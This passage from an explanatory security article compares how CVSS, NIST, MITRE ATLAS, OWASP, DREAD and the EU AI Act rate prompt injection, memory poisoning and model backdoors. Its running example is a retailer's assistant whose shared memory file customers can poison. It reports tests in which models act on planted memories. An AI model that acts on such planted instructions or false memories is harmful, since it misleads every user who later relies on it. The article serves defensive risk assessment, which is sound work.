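The stored attack can therefore score lower than, the same as, or higher than the per-query attack. When it scores higher, this is because of the harm a wrong voltage can do. The score would be the same whether the file kept the voltage for an hour or a year.

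Both scores also assume that the attack works reliably. FIRST reserves the easiest rating for attacks with repeatable success, but Brodt and colleagues point out that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, doesn't produce the same outcome every time, so an analyst might lower both scores. Unreliability hinders the per-query attacker more, because they need a new success for every order, while the other attacker needs only one.

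### What CVSS leaves out

The base metrics mention persistence only under availability. An outage can be "sustained", meaning it lasts while the attack continues, or "persistent", meaning it continues after the attack ends. FIRST rates both as high if the attacker can deny access completely, so persistence doesn't change the score. The integrity metric doesn't make this distinction.

CVSS 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which a company may fill in but which never change the score. Three of them seem relevant to planted attacks:

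- Recovery records whether a system recovers by itself after an attack, needs a person to intervene, or can't recover. This sounds like the difference between an injection that ends with the session and a false note. However, FIRST defines recovery in terms of performance and availability, and an assistant that gives out a wrong voltage is still running normally.
- Automatable records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack across many targets. That matters for per-query attacks. The shopper who changes the shared file needs only one target.
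- Value Density records how much the attacker gains control of with one successful attack. FIRST contrasts a single email client with a central email server, and the shared file is more like the server.

A company can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but this helps only in some cases. If a wrong voltage could predictably cause major injuries, the retailer can raise the score by recording an impact on human safety. Declaring integrity especially important doesn't raise the score, because CVSS assumes high importance by default.

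FIRST explicitly excludes the number of affected customers, financial losses and damage to reputation from CVSS, and expects companies to weigh these factors separately. It is therefore a mistake to treat a CVSS score as a complete risk assessment, and unfair to criticise CVSS for failing to measure total risk.

CVSS also rates flaws without accounting for what an attacker has already done with them. Once the retailer stops customers from changing the shared file, it can close the report on the flaw, but the false voltage stays in the file. A database flaw like the one in McKinsey's assistant Lilli could get the same score whether the database held sales figures or system prompts, although the cleanup would be different.

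### How catalogues of attacks classify persistence

NIST classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal, which doesn't show how long an attack lasts, and also by whether they happen during training or after deployment. This second distinction separates a backdoor in the weights from a prompt injection, but it groups a false memory with a web page that a model reads once, because the attacker plants both after deployment. NIST lists poisoning a retrieval store as a technique of indirect prompt injection and mentions agents' memory only in passing. It deliberately leaves aside how organisations should make decisions about these risks.

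ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more useful here. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that step, and one of the tactics is persistence. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) describes a technique in which an attacker changes an agent's context to influence its behaviour persistently.

Microsoft used ATLAS to classify the "Summarize with AI" prompts, recording the prompt injection under execution and the change to the assistant's memory under persistence. A reader of both entries knows that blocking the link isn't enough, because users also have to check their saved memories.

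Readers can't tell from the ID AML.T0080 alone whether an attack outlives the session, because it covers changes to memory as well as changes to a thread, where the model only rereads earlier messages in the same conversation. Microsoft's post calls the whole technique "Memory Poisoning", which hides this difference. A report on a memory attack should therefore give the more specific ID, AML.T0080.000.

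The retailer's shared file doesn't fit that entry perfectly either. MITRE's *Memory* describes memory as a database specific to one user, so the entry barely covers an attack in which one customer's message affects everyone else. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes a related attack, altering an agent's tools to keep a long-term influence over it. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes another, placing malicious content where an agent's tools will retrieve it, as the seller does with the kettle page. That entry defines the attack by where the content is and doesn't mention how long it stays there.

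OWASP's list for agents has a separate entry, ASI06, for memory and context poisoning. jinnu92, in *ASI06*, contrasts this entry with entries that assume each request starts a fresh conversation. Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, argues that prompt-injection defences alone won't stop attacks that outlive a session, and recommends recording where each memory came from. OWASP's list for language-model applications also addresses persistence, in its category for data and model poisoning. But an operator who uses only that list might classify a false memory as prompt injection and treat it as a problem that ends with the session.

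Brodt and colleagues separate persistence most clearly, making it a stage of its own in their kill chain. They argue that the broad use of "prompt injection" obscures the change from temporary attacks to lasting ones. Natanzi and Tang also find the term insufficient on its own, because the malicious text can come from the user, a retrieved page, a stored memory or a tool.

These catalogues help staff recognise that something may remain after an attack, but none of them gives an estimate of how long the attack will last or how many people it will reach. Staff still have to work out how much what remains matters in their own product.

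### DREAD ratings of attacks on educational models

DREAD is a scoring method that averages five ratings from 0 to 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, used it to rate 50 attacks on language models in education, such as virtual tutors. They rated four attacks as critical, including direct injection. The attacks that change a model's training or weights all scored lower:

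| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Indirect injection | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Backdoor in a pretrained model | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Poisoned pretraining data | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 |

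The ratings for affected users are hard to defend. Zahid and colleagues give direct injection a 10, meaning all stakeholders, and the backdoor a 5, meaning a group of users. A student who types an injection into a tutor may affect nobody else, while everyone who uses the tutor depends on its pretrained model. Zahid and colleagues say they chose the highest possible score when an attack could affect different numbers of users. By that rule, the backdoor should also get a 10, which would raise its average to 8.5.

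"Discoverability" rates how easily an attacker can find the weakness, not how easily the operator can notice the attack. A backdoor that nobody at a school would detect for a year does not score higher for going unnoticed.

DREAD has no rating for duration. If the researchers added one, rated direct injection 2.5 and the pretrained backdoor 10, and left all other ratings unchanged, both attacks would average 7.9. If they also corrected the backdoor's rating for affected users, the backdoor would average 8.75 and rank above direct injection.

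These changes show how sensitive the ranking is, but they don't establish the right order. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones. Averaging is also a poor way to combine the factors, because an attack that affected nobody could still average 8 if it scored 10 on everything else. The earlier estimate of expected harm multiplies the factors instead, so an attack that reaches nobody does no harm and one that lasts twice as long does twice as much.

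### Bug bounties and the EU AI Act

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, also have to decide which flaws are worth most. The rules Google introduced for its AI products in October 2025 had a separate category for persistent, hidden manipulation of another user's AI context, but ranked it below unauthorised actions and the theft of sensitive data. Google therefore gave more weight to what an attack does than to how long it lasts. A false memory about a favourite brand would probably belong in the persistence category, while a memory that made the assistant send out private files could qualify for a higher one.

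Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, names data poisoning and model poisoning. Providers of these systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and on the pretrained components used in training. The article doesn't mention agents' memories or retrieval stores, but it also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs, which could cover attacks on both.

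If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15 also requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later operations. The retailer has a similar problem when it trains new versions on the assistant's past answers. A shopping assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply, though the retailer could use it as a checklist. The article sets no limit on how long an attack may go unnoticed, so a company that follows it still has to choose its own limit.

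### Questions that a product assessment must add

Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Existing methods help with likelihood and impact. To estimate exposure, a company can ask seven more questions about its product:

1. What outlives a session? This includes the weights, the system prompt, memories, shared files, cached answers and chats saved for training.
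2. Who can write to it?
3. How often does the software load it into the model's input?
4. How many users does it reach?
5. How long would a change go unnoticed?
6. Does a clean earlier version exist?
7. Which other products share it?

Staff should answer questions 2 to 7 separately for each item they list under question 1, because the answers can differ greatly within one product, as they do for the retailer's customer notes and product pages.

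Staff may easily get the second question wrong. If customers can persuade the assistant to save things, every customer can write to the shared file, even if the retailer's list of database permissions shows that only the assistant's account can change it. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Staff can estimate an answer to the fifth question with a test. For example, they could put ten harmless errors into the shared file, such as wrong colours for discontinued products, and record how many days pass before anyone reports each one. If colleagues find three of the ten within a month, a real attacker's change could easily last longer than a month. The test is a weaker guide to serious errors, which people might notice sooner, and to deliberately subtle ones, which might take longer to find.

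There may be no good answer to the fifth question for the weights. NIST cites theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, although nobody has shown that they are practical. NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that malicious output does less damage. For example, if the assistant can't email anyone outside the company, a backdoor can't make it email customers' data to outsiders, however long the backdoor stays hidden.

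A clean earlier version is useful only if the attacker can't alter or delete it. Natanzi and Tang list preventing a rollback as one of the attacks insiders can carry out. Someone who doesn't edit the retailer's system prompt should therefore keep the old copies.

The seventh question affects the answers to the others. Another product that reads the same file adds potential victims, and if it can also write to the file, it adds potential attackers. For an open-weight model, the retailer can list its own products built on the same weights, but it can't know who else uses those weights.

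### The retailer's answers before and after an update

Suppose the retailer replaces version 2 of its assistant with version 3, which uses another developer's model. The new model accepts longer inputs, so staff add the whole shared file to every conversation instead of letting the assistant open it when needed. They also give the file to a new agent that helps outside sellers. The figures below are assumptions, and each customer talks to the assistant once a month.

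| Question about the shared file | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What outlives a session? | Every line the assistant saves | The same lines, because the update doesn't clear the file |
| Who can write to it? | Any customer who can persuade the assistant | Customers, and sellers through the new agent |
| How often does the software load it? | In 2,000 conversations a day | In all 100,000 conversations a day |
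| How long would a change go unnoticed? | About 7 days | About 30 days, while staff learn what normal answers look like |
| How many customers does it reach in that time? | About 14,000 | About 3 million |
| Does a clean earlier version exist? | Yes, among the last four weekly copies | Probably not, since all four copies may contain the change |
| Which other products share it? | None | The agent for sellers |

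If an attacker adds an instruction to the file, version 3 loads it into more than 200 times as many conversations before anyone notices. The model won't follow the instruction every time, and a false voltage for one kettle matters only to people who ask about that kettle. But the CVSS base score for the flaw could be the same in both versions, because it doesn't account for the number of customers or days.

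The answers also affect one another. Four weekly copies are enough if staff notice a change within a week, because at least two of the copies are older than the change. If staff take 30 days to notice, the attacker's line may be in every copy. The retailer could solve this by keeping copies for six months, which costs almost nothing for a text file, but staff would realise that only if they reassessed the product after the update.

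An update can also make old planted text more effective without any new action by the attacker. In the e-commerce tests by Xie and colleagues, GLM-5.1 saved planted material far less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but it acted on all the planted material it later loaded, compared with 39.6% for Llama. If the retailer switched from a model like Llama to one like GLM while 600 customers had a false note, and the software loaded each note once a month, the number of affected conversations would rise from about 238 to 600 a month, even though the new model would save far fewer new false notes.

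The real increase would probably be smaller, because each model's activation rate covers only material it had saved itself. GLM may have saved only the most convincing cases, and it might reject some of the notes that Llama accepted. The example still shows why testing version 3 against new injections doesn't show how it will treat notes it inherits from version 2.

Defences may not carry over to a new model either, as the tests in *Hidden in Memory* showed. If the retailer copies its old system prompt into version 3, staff can't assume that a warning in it against false memories still works.

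Replacing the base model improves some of the assessment's answers because it removes any backdoor in the old weights, although the new model can learn some of the same slant from past chats. The retailer must also ask who made the new model file and whether its chat template matches the developer's original. An assessment of version 2 can't cover these questions because staff hadn't chosen the new file yet.

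A product that was safe at release can become unsafe through normal maintenance. According to NIST, attackers have sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and submitted altered malware samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Both attacks relied on developers continuing to train the system on new data.

NIST adds that a security test result can become outdated when someone invents a new attack, developers collect more data, or the model becomes more capable. The retailer should therefore repeat the assessment after a change to the model, its training data, its tools or the way it loads stored text. It should also do so at regular intervals, because memories accumulate even when staff change nothing. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the official check that a system meets the Act's rules, after a substantial modification.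 A retailer whose system is not high-risk has to set its own rule for when to reassess.

The test should use a copy of the notes, files and product pages that version 3 will inherit. Staff often test a new model with an empty memory because this is simpler and protects customers' privacy, but an empty memory contains none of the text an attacker may already have planted.
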